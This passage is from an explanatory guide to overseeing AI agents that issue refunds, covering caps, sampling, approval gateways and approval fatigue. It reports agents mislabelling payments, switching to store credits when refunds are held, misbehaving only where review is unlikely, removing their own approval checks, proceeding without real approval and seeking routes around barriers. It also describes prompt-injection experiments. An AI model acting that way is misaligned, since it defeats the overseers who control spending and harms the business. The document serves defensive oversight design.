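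Individual limits were enough for ten agents, but with 1,000 agents exposure reached about $12 million, or 48 times the tolerance. That multiple is less alarming than it sounds, because Mohammadi kept the tolerance at $250,000 regardless of the number of agents. A company with 1,000 agents would probably be larger than one with 50 and able to tolerate more exposure. If the tolerance had also grown 20-fold, exposure would have been 2.4 times the tolerance, the same as with 50 agents. The result still shows that a company that adds agents without changing its limits accepts more risk with each one.

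Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once their observed losses reach the tolerance. When it received loss data instantly, it worked almost as well as the shared account, and exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When the data arrived 50 steps late, exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no shared control. A retailer that discovers wrong refunds weeks later would have the same problem with a loss-based circuit breaker.

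### The cost of refusing purchases

The shared account allowed every routine purchase before the price warning, but only 14% of those the warning prompted. Some of the refused purchases may have been sensible, since buying before a price rise often is. The account had then reached its limit, so it also refused routine purchases until the next period began.

A larger account would refuse fewer actions but give less protection. When Mohammadi set the account at twice the company's tolerance, the company exceeded that tolerance in up to 33% of runs. At half the tolerance, the account still allowed 93% of routine purchases, so a company that mostly makes routine purchases could choose a fairly strict limit.

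Capping how much of a shared account each group of agents can use can protect the rest of the business from one rogue group. In another test, a rogue group used so much of the account that an innocent group could complete only 48% of its work. After Mohammadi capped each group at 60% of the account, the innocent group completed 89%.

The company can also let a person approve a limited number of exceptions. With up to 50 exceptions per period, 93% of purchases after the warning went through, which added $75,000 in exposure. The software left the main limit unchanged and recorded the exceptions separately, so that a manager looking at the account later could tell risks that somebody had accepted from those that got through unnoticed.

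### The cost of wrong charges

The account stays within the tolerance only if it charges enough for each purchase. When Mohammadi halved the charges, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. When he quadrupled them, the account allowed only 5% of the proposed spending. Charges that are too high are easier to correct, because employees will complain about refused purchases, whereas charges that are too low cause no trouble until the losses occur.

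The event that prompts the purchases can also change the right charge. In one test, such an event cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, so purchases lost 75% of their value on average, but the account still charged 52%. The company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs while the account showed it safely within the limit. Raising the charges during the event helped only if it happened almost immediately. A delay of five steps still left 39% of runs over the tolerance, and a delay of ten was no better than not raising them at all.

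Dishonest labels caused even more overruns. When colluding agents described final transfers as refundable, the account charged too little for them, and 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance. The company's own software should therefore decide what type of payment each request is, and use the highest plausible charge if it can't tell.

Charging by type is worthwhile when an agent's actions differ. With a mix of refundable and final payments, it allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a cap on the full amount, with the same protection. The ratio fell to 1.2 as the payments became more alike. A retailer whose agent issues only card refunds would gain little from it and can simply cap the dollar total.

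The simulation depends on many agents reacting to the same event. To see whether they do, Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of agents. In one, researchers had planted instructions in material that agents read while working on different tasks. A single planted instruction led 84% of the agents, on average, to take the same outside action. Mohammadi concludes that shared triggers are usual, but the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that agents often react alike when they meet the same instruction or task. The other test gave agents identical tasks, which makes much of their agreement unsurprising. Neither test measured how often a company's agents meet a shared trigger in ordinary work.

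### A daily cap on the retailer's refunds

The invented retailer's small refunds average $36,000 a day, so a daily cap of $45,000 leaves room for busy days up to 25% above the average. If a courier's system wrongly marks 800 parcels as lost, customers might claim another $48,000 that day. The cap would stop the agent at $45,000 instead of letting it pay out $84,000.

The cap applies equally to right and wrong refunds. If the 800 false claims all arrived first thing in the morning, they could use up the $45,000, and customers with genuine claims would have to wait. The cap therefore limits the loss on any day to $45,000, but the loss could still be more than the $9,000 above normal.

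When the agent reaches the cap, the gateway can hold the remaining requests. Reviewing all 650 would take about 43 hours, so an employee should first read a few and look for a common cause. If the requests look genuine, she can raise the cap for the day. If most of them mention the same courier, she can leave the agent stopped until somebody calls the courier.

Refunds also vary with the season. If they double after the holidays and arrive evenly through the day, the agent will reach the cap at about three in the afternoon. The retailer should raise the cap in advance for that season. Otherwise employees will get used to raising it every afternoon and may also raise it on a day when something is wrong.

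No reasonable cap would catch a rise in the agent's error rate from 2% to 6%. Wrong refunds would increase from $720 to $2,160 a day. Even if the extra $1,440 all came on top of the usual refunds, the daily total would be only $37,440. The retailer's residual loss would triple, from $16,200 to $48,600 a month, but refunds would never reach the cap. A cap low enough to catch the increase would stop the agent on many normal days.

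### Reviewing a random sample

To detect the higher error rate, the retailer could have employees review a random 2% of the small refunds, or 360 a month. The reviews would take 24 hours a month and cost $1,440, as much as the extra wrong refunds cost in one day. If reviewers still recognise 80% of wrong refunds, they will find about 6 a month at the old error rate and 17 at the new one.

Refunds average $60, so stopping the incorrect ones found in the sample saves less than the sampling costs. But a 6% error rate costs the retailer an extra $32,400 a month, so finding it a month sooner would pay for almost two years of sampling.

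The number of errors reviewers find varies by chance. If the retailer investigated whenever reviewers found at least 12 errors in a month, it would have a false alarm roughly once every six years. It would detect a rise in the error rate to 6% within a month more than nine times out of ten, but a rise to 3% would trigger an investigation in only about one month in six. A retailer that wants to detect small changes quickly therefore needs a larger sample.

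Reviewers should also record why each refund was wrong. If the agent kept applying an old 60-day returns period and wrongly paid 1,000 customers a month, the extra refunds would come to $2,000 a day, well under the cap. The sample would include about 20 of them, and reviewers would recognise about 16 as wrong. The retailer could then see from the recorded reasons that these errors had the same cause, and which instruction to correct.

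If the retailer only wants to measure errors, employees can review the sample after the agent has paid, so no customer has to wait. If it also wants to stop dishonest claims, the gateway has to hold the sampled refunds before payment.

### Sampling in proportion to amount

Auditors often use monetary unit sampling, which selects individual dollars rather than payments, so larger payments have a greater chance of selection. The small refunds total $1,080,000 a month, so to select 360 of them the retailer would choose one dollar in every 3,000 and review the refund that contains it. A $300 refund has a 10% chance of selection, a $60 refund has a 2% chance, and a $15 refund has a 0.5% chance.

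This makes it easy to estimate how much money is going to the wrong people, because each wrong refund in the sample represents about $3,000 of wrong refunds overall. If reviewers found six in a month, the retailer would estimate $18,000, or $22,500 after allowing for the 20% of wrong refunds that reviewers miss. The true figure in the example is $21,600.

It also directs employees' time to the reviews that save the most. Reviewing a $300 refund, just below the threshold, costs $4 and saves $3.60 on average, for a net cost of 40 cents. The net cost of reviewing a $60 refund is $3.28.

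The method is poor at finding harm that has little to do with the amount. When Delta's assistant cancelled the wrong flight, the passenger received $11.20, and a refund of that size would have about a 1 in 270 chance of being selected. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses gets no refund, so they could never appear in the sample. The retailer should therefore also review some customer conversations chosen with equal probability, including those that ended without a payment.

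### Why random review is harder to exploit

A dishonest customer who knows the $333 threshold can claim $330 with no risk of review, just as officials kept contracts below procurement thresholds. If claims are sampled in proportion to their amount, the same claim has an 11% chance of review. She can reduce the risk by asking for less, but she can't remove it. Splitting the claim hardly helps, because the smaller claims together have almost the same chance of review as the large one.

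Her risk of being caught grows if she keeps making false claims. A false $300 claim has a 10% chance of being reviewed, and reviewers catch 80% of wrong refunds, so it has an 8% chance of being refused. If she makes ten such claims, the chance that reviewers catch at least one is about 57%. They can then check her earlier refunds, including those nobody reviewed at the time.

Random review does much less to deter someone who plans to cheat only once. If the retailer merely refuses her claim when it catches her, a false $300 claim is still worth $276 to her on average. To make the claim unprofitable, getting caught would have to cost her more than $3,450, and few retailers could impose such a penalty. The retailer can instead review refunds more often where cheating is most tempting. If it reviewed half of all refunds between $300 and $333, it would catch 40% of the false ones. The net cost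 would be small because reviewing refunds of that size saves almost as much as it costs.

The gateway should choose which refunds to review, and the agent should not have access to that choice. Otherwise, a model deliberately working against the retailer could avoid review by misbehaving only on refunds that would not be reviewed. Suppose such a model sent an accomplice one $300 refund every hour, spread over many accounts. The refunds would total $7,200 a day, too little to reach the $45,000 cap, and no account would reach the limit per customer. If each refund had a 10% chance of review and reviewers caught 80% of the false refunds they saw, they would have an 86% chance of stopping at least one within the first day. If the model wrote such convincing reasons that reviewers caught only 20%, the chance would fall to 38%.

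## Building the approval step

When a refund is above $333 or would exceed one of the retailer's limits, the gateway holds it until an employee approves or rejects it. The approval step includes the rule that triggers the hold, the request the employee reads, and the software that carries out the decision. Even with a good threshold, a company can lose money if its agent can bypass this step or if the system makes a different payment from the one an employee approved.

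### Where to put the rule

A company could write "ask before refunding more than $333" into the agent's instructions, the program that runs the agent, or the payment system. A rule in the instructions works only if the model follows it. According to OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, an agent may offer a refund it isn't supposed to, and the best remedy is clear policies and examples. But OpenAI adds that agents can still make mistakes or be tricked even with all the recommended precautions, and it tells developers to keep approvals switched on for outside tools so that users confirm every operation, even reads. That may suit a personal assistant, but at the retailer it would require a person to approve every order lookup.

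A rule in the program that runs the agent is stronger, because ordinary code compares the two amounts. It still fails if the agent can get around that program, as PocketOS's agent did with the token it found. The rule is safest in the payment system, or in a gateway that holds the only key to that system.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems that let users set permissions for agents, and finds that few combine little work for the user, precise rules, and enforcement by code that always treats the same request the same way. Commercial agents tend to offer a choice between constant permission requests and an AI model that judges what is safe, and users cannot always control that model. A refund threshold avoids this choice because simple code can compare the amount with a limit and let most refunds through without asking anyone.

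In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) show how much a check outside the model can do. They gave two small language models office tasks containing planted malicious instructions. In half the runs, every action went through, while in the rest a separate program compared each important action with the user's restrictions and blocked anything forbidden or unclear.

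| Runs out of 120 | First model, no check | First model, with check | Second model, no check | Second model, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model proposed a forbidden action | 58 | 58 | 64 | 64 |
| Forbidden action took effect | 52 | 6 | 58 | 7 |
| Legitimate task completed | 104 | 100 | 110 | 106 |

The check did not reduce how often the models proposed forbidden actions, but far fewer of those actions took effect. Both models are much weaker than the ones companies use today, so the number of forbidden proposals is a poor guide to current agents. The check also needed complete records of what the agent had done, which is much more information than a refund threshold needs. When some records were missing, it blocked so much that only 77% of legitimate tasks finished.

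The company also has to control the agent's credentials. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that any person or agent with a business's secret key can do anything in the business's Stripe account, including issue refunds. A restricted key allows only the actions the business selects. Anthropic advises customers who connect Claude to Stripe to use a read-only restricted key, which lets the agent answer billing questions but not pay anyone. The retailer's agent has to pay people, so the retailer should either keep the key in the gateway or use one that the payment system recognises as an agent's.

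### Stripe's approval rules

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, now has an approval step for agents. According to its *Set up two-party approvals*, a business can tag a key as belonging to an agent, and Stripe then holds some of that agent's actions for approval by default. The business can add rules for other actions.

| Action | Can a rule also cover employees? | Held by default for agents? |
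|---|---|---|
| Refund, or cancel a subscription | Yes | Yes |
| Make a payout, outbound payment or transfer, or convert currency | No | Yes |
| Issue a credit note or change a customer's balance | Yes | No |
| Create a customer payment or subscription | Yes | No |
| Invite an administrator or change a bank account | Yes | No |
| Change an approval rule | Yes | No |

The third row leaves a gap. If Stripe holds a refund, an agent whose API key allows it could credit the customer's balance instead, and the default rules would not stop it. Project Vend's shopkeeper agent made a similar switch, giving fewer discounts but more refunds and store credits. A retailer that sets a threshold for refunds should set one for credits too.

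Suppose the retailer's agent requests a $600 refund. Stripe returns an approval-required error and creates an approval request, which a reviewer can answer on the web or in Stripe's mobile app. If the reviewer approves it, Stripe completes the refund without further action from the agent. If the reviewer denies it, no refund is issued. The agent's software has to treat the error as an instruction to wait. If it treats the error as a failure, the agent may tell the customer that her refund failed, or ask again and leave two requests for the same refund in the queue.

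Stripe lists no minimum amount for its default refund rule. Without a minimum, employees at the example retailer would have to review every refund, so the retailer can add a condition that applies the rule only above $333. Stripe also offers conditions based on whether an employee or an agent is acting, and on how many requests arrive within a set time. The second of these counts requests rather than adding up their amounts, so it can't replace a cumulative cap. Only one active rule can apply to a given action, so the retailer should put the amount and rate conditions in the same rule, joined by "or". A rule can also block an action outright, which puts that action in the "never act" tier.

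Administrators can change or delete the default rules. This is reasonable because few businesses could review every refund, but one administrator with a long queue could remove the control in a minute. Stripe lets a business require approval for creating, changing or deleting an approval rule. The retailer should turn on this requirement first, because every other rule depends on it.

### Approving one exact payment

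An employee who approves a $400 refund to one card has not agreed to $450, or to a different card. But if approval only gives the agent permission to try again, the system can easily issue a refund the employee didn't approve. The agent sends a second call, and the amount may differ because the agent misread something, the customer wrote in the meantime, or the agent added return postage. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains how European payment rules guard against this when a payer confirms an online payment. The rules tie the payer's code to the amount and the payee, and a change to either makes the code invalid.

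The gateway can do the same by storing the original call and sending it to the payment system once the employee approves it. The agent has to make a new request to change anything, so an employee may have to approve the same refund twice over a few dollars of postage. The retailer can avoid most of this repeated work by having the agent calculate the full amount before it asks for approval.

Each approval should also work only once, or a retry after a timeout could turn one approved refund into two. The gateway should also check, just before it pays, that the order still has an unpaid claim, because circumstances can change while a request awaits approval. Suppose a customer requests a refund for a sofa on Monday and accepts a replacement on Tuesday. Approving the refund on Wednesday would compensate her twice. Approvals that last for a whole session, like those for file changes in Tencent's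 coding agent, provide none of this protection. They are convenient for edits that a programmer can undo, but poorly suited to payments.

### When nobody answers

AWS warns that an approval process without a time limit can leave an agent waiting forever. It recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. At Stripe, a request expires after 14 days if nobody has approved it, and the refund does not go out. That protects the retailer's money, but a customer with a broken refrigerator could wait two weeks without an answer. The retailer should run its own timer and send the request to a second reviewer after, say, four working hours. It should also name its reviewers individually, because Stripe does not email people who are reviewers only through their role.

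On the invented retailer's figures, the default should be to pay a $600 refund when no reviewer answers. Paying without review would cost the retailer $9 on average, because 2% of refunds are wrong and it recovers a quarter of the money from those. Refusing would cost $49 on average, because 98% of requests are correct and each wrongful refusal costs $50 in complaints and lost business.

The 2% figure is flawed because, if requests pay out automatically after four hours, a dishonest customer only has to make a claim when the queue is long. If more than 10% of unanswered requests were wrong, refusing them would be cheaper than paying them. A retailer willing to pay $600 refunds without review should raise its threshold openly instead of paying them unreviewed only when the queue is long. Passing the request to a second reviewer is better than automatically paying or refusing it. This adds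 about $2 for the customer's extra wait to the cost of the review the retailer had already planned.

Waiting for approval can be riskier than acting. If an agent asks to freeze an account that a thief seems to be emptying, the loss grows every hour the request goes unanswered. An employee can lift a freeze in seconds, so the better default is to freeze the account and notify someone.

### Who approves, and when two people should

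Stripe does not let people approve their own requests. With an agent, it is less obvious who made the request. If a service employee tells the agent to refund a friend and then approves the refund, the agent is recorded as the requester, but the employee has controlled the whole payment. Stripe treats an agent's key as separate from the account's administrator, so that a business with only one user can still have approvals. This lets the owner of a one-person shop, who has no colleague to ask, catch the agent's mistakes. A larger company should record who instructed the agent and send the request to someone else for approval.

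The reviewer also needs the authority to spend the money and enough knowledge to judge the claim. For example, a service employee who can spot a crack in a photograph of a kettle probably can't tell whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine.

For very large payments, a company may want two people to approve. Suppose the retailer's first reviewer misses 20% of wrong refunds and a second reviewer catches 80% of those. The second review then saves 0.24 cents per dollar of the refund, so a $4 review pays for itself on refunds above about $1,667. This assumes that the second reviewer judges the case independently. If her colleague's approval reassures her and she catches only 40% of what he missed, the break-even refund rises to about $3,333. She should therefore decide before she sees his answer. At Stripe, one reviewer's approval is enough to complete the action, so a retailer that wants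 two would have to add the second check in its own gateway.

Some actions should require approval from two people, whatever the amount. Changing an approval rule moves no money, but it may affect thousands of later payments. The same is true of changing the bank account that receives the company's payouts.

### What to record

AWS recommends logging who made each decision, when, and why. Stripe records each request and its approval or denial, and also when someone creates, changes, switches off or deletes a rule. It sends the business's software separate notices when a request expires, when an approved action succeeds and when one fails. The retailer should save these notices too. A log that shows only approvals would make a refund look finished when the payment had failed, and it would leave out customers whose requests expired unanswered.

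The retailer should also record the exact call, what the reviewer saw on screen, the rule that triggered the review, and how long the review took. If a refund later proves wrong, these records show whether the reviewer overlooked something or never had the information. They also provide the review cost for the break-even formula. To estimate the catch rate, the retailer has to recheck a sample of approved refunds, because a log of decisions doesn't show which ones were mistaken.

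### What the reviewer should see

AWS lists four things that a request should contain. For a damaged refrigerator, the invented retailer's request might look like this.

| AWS's item | The retailer's request |
|---|---|
| Description of the action | Refund $600 to the card that paid for the order |
| The agent's reasoning | The customer reports a dented door, and the returns policy covers damage in transit |
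| Assessment of the impact | $600, of which the retailer would recover little if the claim is false |
| History of what the agent has done | Found the order; did not ask for a photograph; the customer has had two refunds this year |

The history is the most useful line here because it shows that the agent accepted the damage without evidence. The gateway should fill in the amount, card and history from its own records. The agent should write only the reasoning, and the screen should label it as the agent's, because an agent that has misunderstood a claim will explain it just as confidently as one that hasn't. The request should also quote the relevant part of the returns policy so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory or the agent's paraphrase.

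To test how much the approval screen matters, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four screens and 12 decisions. Half of the decisions involved an action that broke the user's restrictions. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer who sees only the final step has no reason to refuse.

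The simplest screen briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third added the user's original restrictions and a full chronological log of earlier events. The last screen contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect in one place, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

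| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restrictions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Restrictions and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. It is less certain that the arrangement also helps. After adjustment, reviewers shown the combined effect approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those shown the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Only 20 people used each screen, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis.

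The best screen didn't help reviewers catch violations that depended on several earlier steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the combined effect. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of steps, and that a diagram or step-by-step account might work better. At the retailer, this could happen with an order that has already gone through an exchange, a partial credit and a price adjustment. A reviewer would need to see how each of these changed the amount still owed.

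The summaries in the study were also always correct. In a separate test, the software meant to produce them missed 13 of 120 violations. Reviewers at a company that used it would therefore sometimes get a reassuring summary of a forbidden action, and they might trust it more than a raw log. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking each statement in a summary to the events behind it and marking where evidence is missing.

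A better screen might not save the invented retailer money. The best screen stopped another 31% of unsafe requests compared with the short description, which would save about $2.78 per request on a $600 refund. But reviewers also refused nearly 6% more of the legitimate requests, which would cost about $2.86 at $50 for each wrongful refusal, and the extra 17 seconds would cost another 28 cents. On these figures, the better screen would save money only on refunds above roughly $680.

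That calculation is too pessimistic if the volunteers were unusually suspicious, as people may well be when half of the requests are bad. The difference in legitimate approvals was only 7 requests out of 120, which could be due to chance. But the calculation shows why a company should measure wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals. The retailer could also give reviewers a third option, a button for requesting a photograph or receipt from the customer. An uncertain reviewer would then have less reason to refuse a customer who is owed the money.

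### Agents that ask before acting

Many agents also ask for permission when no gateway forces them to, because their developers have trained or instructed them to. This is a separate layer of protection, which developers have begun to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes tests in which OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a written confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase.

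| Model | Unauthorised transactions, no confirmation policy | Unauthorised transactions, with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Written instructions cut unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths or more in the three older models. They helped Astra less, since it made far fewer to begin with, and its rate was still 4.3% with the policy in place. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so ordinary rates are probably lower. The figures also leave out unnecessary questions, so a model could score perfectly by asking about everything, even though this would save users no work.

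Asking is useful only if the agent waits for the answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which the intended targets were hard to break into and other systems seemed within reach. The institute's account in the system card says that Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated. It may also have suspected that the exercise was a simulation, so the result is uncertain evidence about real work. A payment system that holds the money until an employee decides would not have this problem.

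Agents may also look for another route after a refusal. In another set of OpenAI's tests, models met barriers they should have respected, such as an access-denied message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but the same behavior would matter if an agent that was refused approval for a refund could issue a credit instead.

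In a simulation of OpenAI's own coding work, reviewing software flagged 34 serious cases in 54,218 tasks for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's cases, an employee asked for an hourly helper to fix failing tests, and Astra gave the helper every available permission and switched off approval for the helper's individual actions. An agent should therefore have no access to the settings of its own approval step.

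Long assignments seem to make the habit less reliable. OpenAI tested "dots", its always-on agents, on series of tasks whose limits changed, often without anyone telling the agents. The agents moderately exceeded their permission in 8.6% of runs when five tasks separated the first from the last, and in 19.7% when ten did. They did better when the change was explicit, and passed all 17 such cases in another test.

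The habit can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI reported that in coding work GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, while Astra improved on GPT-5.6. A company that updates its model should test this again, not assume the newer model is more careful. The 2026 incidents in which agents acted outside their authorised scope show why a company cannot rely on this layer alone.

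Asking first is still worthwhile because it covers mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for. If Delta's assistant had asked Colleen McCarthy whether she wanted to cancel both flights, she would have said no. But the agent has to ask the right person. Under OpenAI's policy, the agent asks the user, but the retailer's user is a customer who wants a refund and will always approve it. For payments, the agent's instructions have to direct its questions to an employee.

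### Faults to look for

The retailer can test the approval step with a trial account before launch and after any change to the model, tools or rules.

| Test | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Approve a $400 refund, then change the amount to $450 or change the card | The payment goes through on the old approval |
| Leave a request unanswered past its deadline | The system pays it, or no second reviewer hears about it |
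| While a refund is on hold, try to give the customer the money through a credit, a gift card or another key | Any of these works without a new request |
| Send an approved refund twice | The customer receives two payments |
| Have the employee who instructed the agent approve the refund | The system accepts the approval |
| Have one administrator delete the refund rule | The deletion takes effect without a second person |
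| Pick ten of last month's approvals and look them up | The log lacks the reviewer, the reason or the exact payment |

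## Whether approval holds as volume grows

Even a well-designed approval step depends on how many requests one person has to answer. Suppose the invented retailer has one reviewer on duty for 160 hours a month. Its 2,000 large refunds a month arrive at an average of 12.5 an hour, and she can review 15 an hour at four minutes each. She has about 27 hours a month to spare, but a modest rise in requests would leave customers waiting for hours.

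### How a small increase becomes a long wait

Requests don't arrive at even intervals. Several may come in together, and any that find the reviewer busy have to wait. In the standard model of a simple queue, the average time from request to decision, in hours, is

time = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per hour − requests per hour)

| Growth in requests | Requests per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
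| None | 12.5 | 24 minutes |
| 8% | 13.5 | 40 minutes |
| 16% | 14.5 | 2 hours |
| 20% | 15 | Grows without limit |

With 16% more requests, the average number in the system, including the one under review, rises from 5 to 29.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, only while the reviewer is on duty, and that she takes them in order. It also assumes that her review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The result is a long-run average wait, which a single busy week would not reach. If every review took exactly four minutes, the average wait would be 14 minutes at the current volume and about an hour after 16% growth. Customers who write overnight or all at once after a holiday would make the wait longer. In each case, the wait rises much faster than the number of requests.

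A second full-time reviewer would cut the retailer's two-hour wait to about five minutes but would cost $9,600 a month, and each reviewer would be idle half the time. Having a colleague help only when ten or more requests are waiting would be cheaper.

Faster reviews would also work. At three minutes each, the reviewer could handle 20 an hour, and the average time would fall to 11 minutes. But the minute saved is worth only $1, and an unreviewed $600 refund loses $9 on average. So faster reviews save money only if the catch rate falls by less than 11 percentage points, from 80% to no lower than 69%.

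At first, the cheapest remedy is to raise the threshold so that the agent issues the 320 smallest of these refunds without review. If they average $375, each review saves $4.50 and costs $4, so giving up all 320 reviews costs the retailer a net $160 a month. Raising the threshold again after more growth would cost more, because the refunds that lose their review would be larger. The retailer could also have software review some requests.

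If the retailer does none of these things, the reviewer may read less of each request. This decline in attention as requests accumulate is called approval fatigue. It shortens the queue, so a manager who looks only at waiting times will see an improvement.

### What a high acceptance rate means

Most figures on how people answer approval requests come from coding agents. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic gives the figure while arguing that frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue. The figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the proposed actions may have deserved approval.

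The acceptance rate reveals little about how well a reviewer catches errors. In the retailer's invented figures, 40 of 2,000 requests are wrong. A reviewer who stops 32 of those and approves the rest has an acceptance rate of 98.4%. One who has nearly stopped reading and catches only 8 has a rate of 99.6%. The second reviewer lets through four times as many wrong refunds, but a manager would hardly notice the difference in the rate.

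Anthropic's acceptance rate would be more informative if the company had also counted how many of the actions were bad, or shown that acceptance rises as a session goes on. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent continue with another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Someone who finds that refusing makes little difference has less reason to read the next request.

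Users can also stop answering prompts altogether. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

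Anthropic's interpretation is that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users check each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. At least some of the reduced supervision may therefore have been justified.

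The same figures can also be read less favorably. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, and they may have been more permissive from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the same results under a subheading saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

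Interrupting an agent is a useful form of oversight for a programmer, who can stop it halfway through an hour of edits and restore the files. At the retailer, the payment system issues a refund in a moment, so an employee who notices a bad refund can only stop the next one.

### What people approve in experiments

Yan (2026) tested approval directly in August 2026 with 113 Americans who did not work in software (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Each participant supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreaches, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

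One group had to approve or refuse every action. A second group saw only the ten actions not allowed by an automated reviewer, which is a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions. The third group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and then answered any prompts those rules produced.

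| | Approved every action | Automated review first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when shown | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Yan registered the main outcomes before collecting the data. After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. They also blocked less overreach than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules did not reliably save time or bring the outcome closer to what participants had earlier said they wanted.

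An exploratory analysis suggests that the protection failed at the approval step. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Yan can't tell why they approved more than the other groups did. They might have felt that their rules already protected them, and participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. So a company that places an action in the "wait for approval" tier only postpones the decision.

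The 40% in the first group is the most worrying number for a company that relies on approval, because approval can evidently fail on the first day, before fatigue sets in. These people made 18 decisions in under two and a half minutes, so they were not tired. Reducing the prompts to ten did not noticeably improve their judgement, though the experiment was not designed to isolate that effect.

However, some of the approved actions were hardly mistakes. Of the first group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but few would mind. Excluding that action, the group approved 32% of the overreaching actions. Participants also had no real money at stake and no written policy to check against, so a trained employee with the returns policy on her screen should do better.

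Bad requests are also rarer in her queue than they were in the studies, and people are worse at finding rare targets. Only 2% of the retailer's requests are wrong, whereas 39% of the actions Yan's agent took were overreaching, and half of the decisions in the approval-screen study by Hossain and colleagues involved a forbidden action. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as an airport screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Searching a picture differs from judging a claim, but a company should expect a lower catch rate in a real queue than in a test full of bad requests.

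Hospitals have a longer record of this problem. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many overrides were reasonable because the alert didn't matter for that patient, so an override rate has the same weakness as Claude Code's acceptance rate. But a doctor who rightly dismisses nineteen alerts has good reason to expect the twentieth to be irrelevant too.

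### When users switch approval off

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) list failed review by the user as one of several causes of damage by coding agents. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which agents lost, corrupted or leaked files, or could have. Failed review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the action would do. Some reports fall into both groups.

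Designing an approval step as if people had to use it is risky. According to Zhong and colleagues, users who switched prompts off accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of them in a session. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Most reviewers at a retailer can't switch off the gateway, but they can approve everything, which has the same effect and leaves a log full of approvals.

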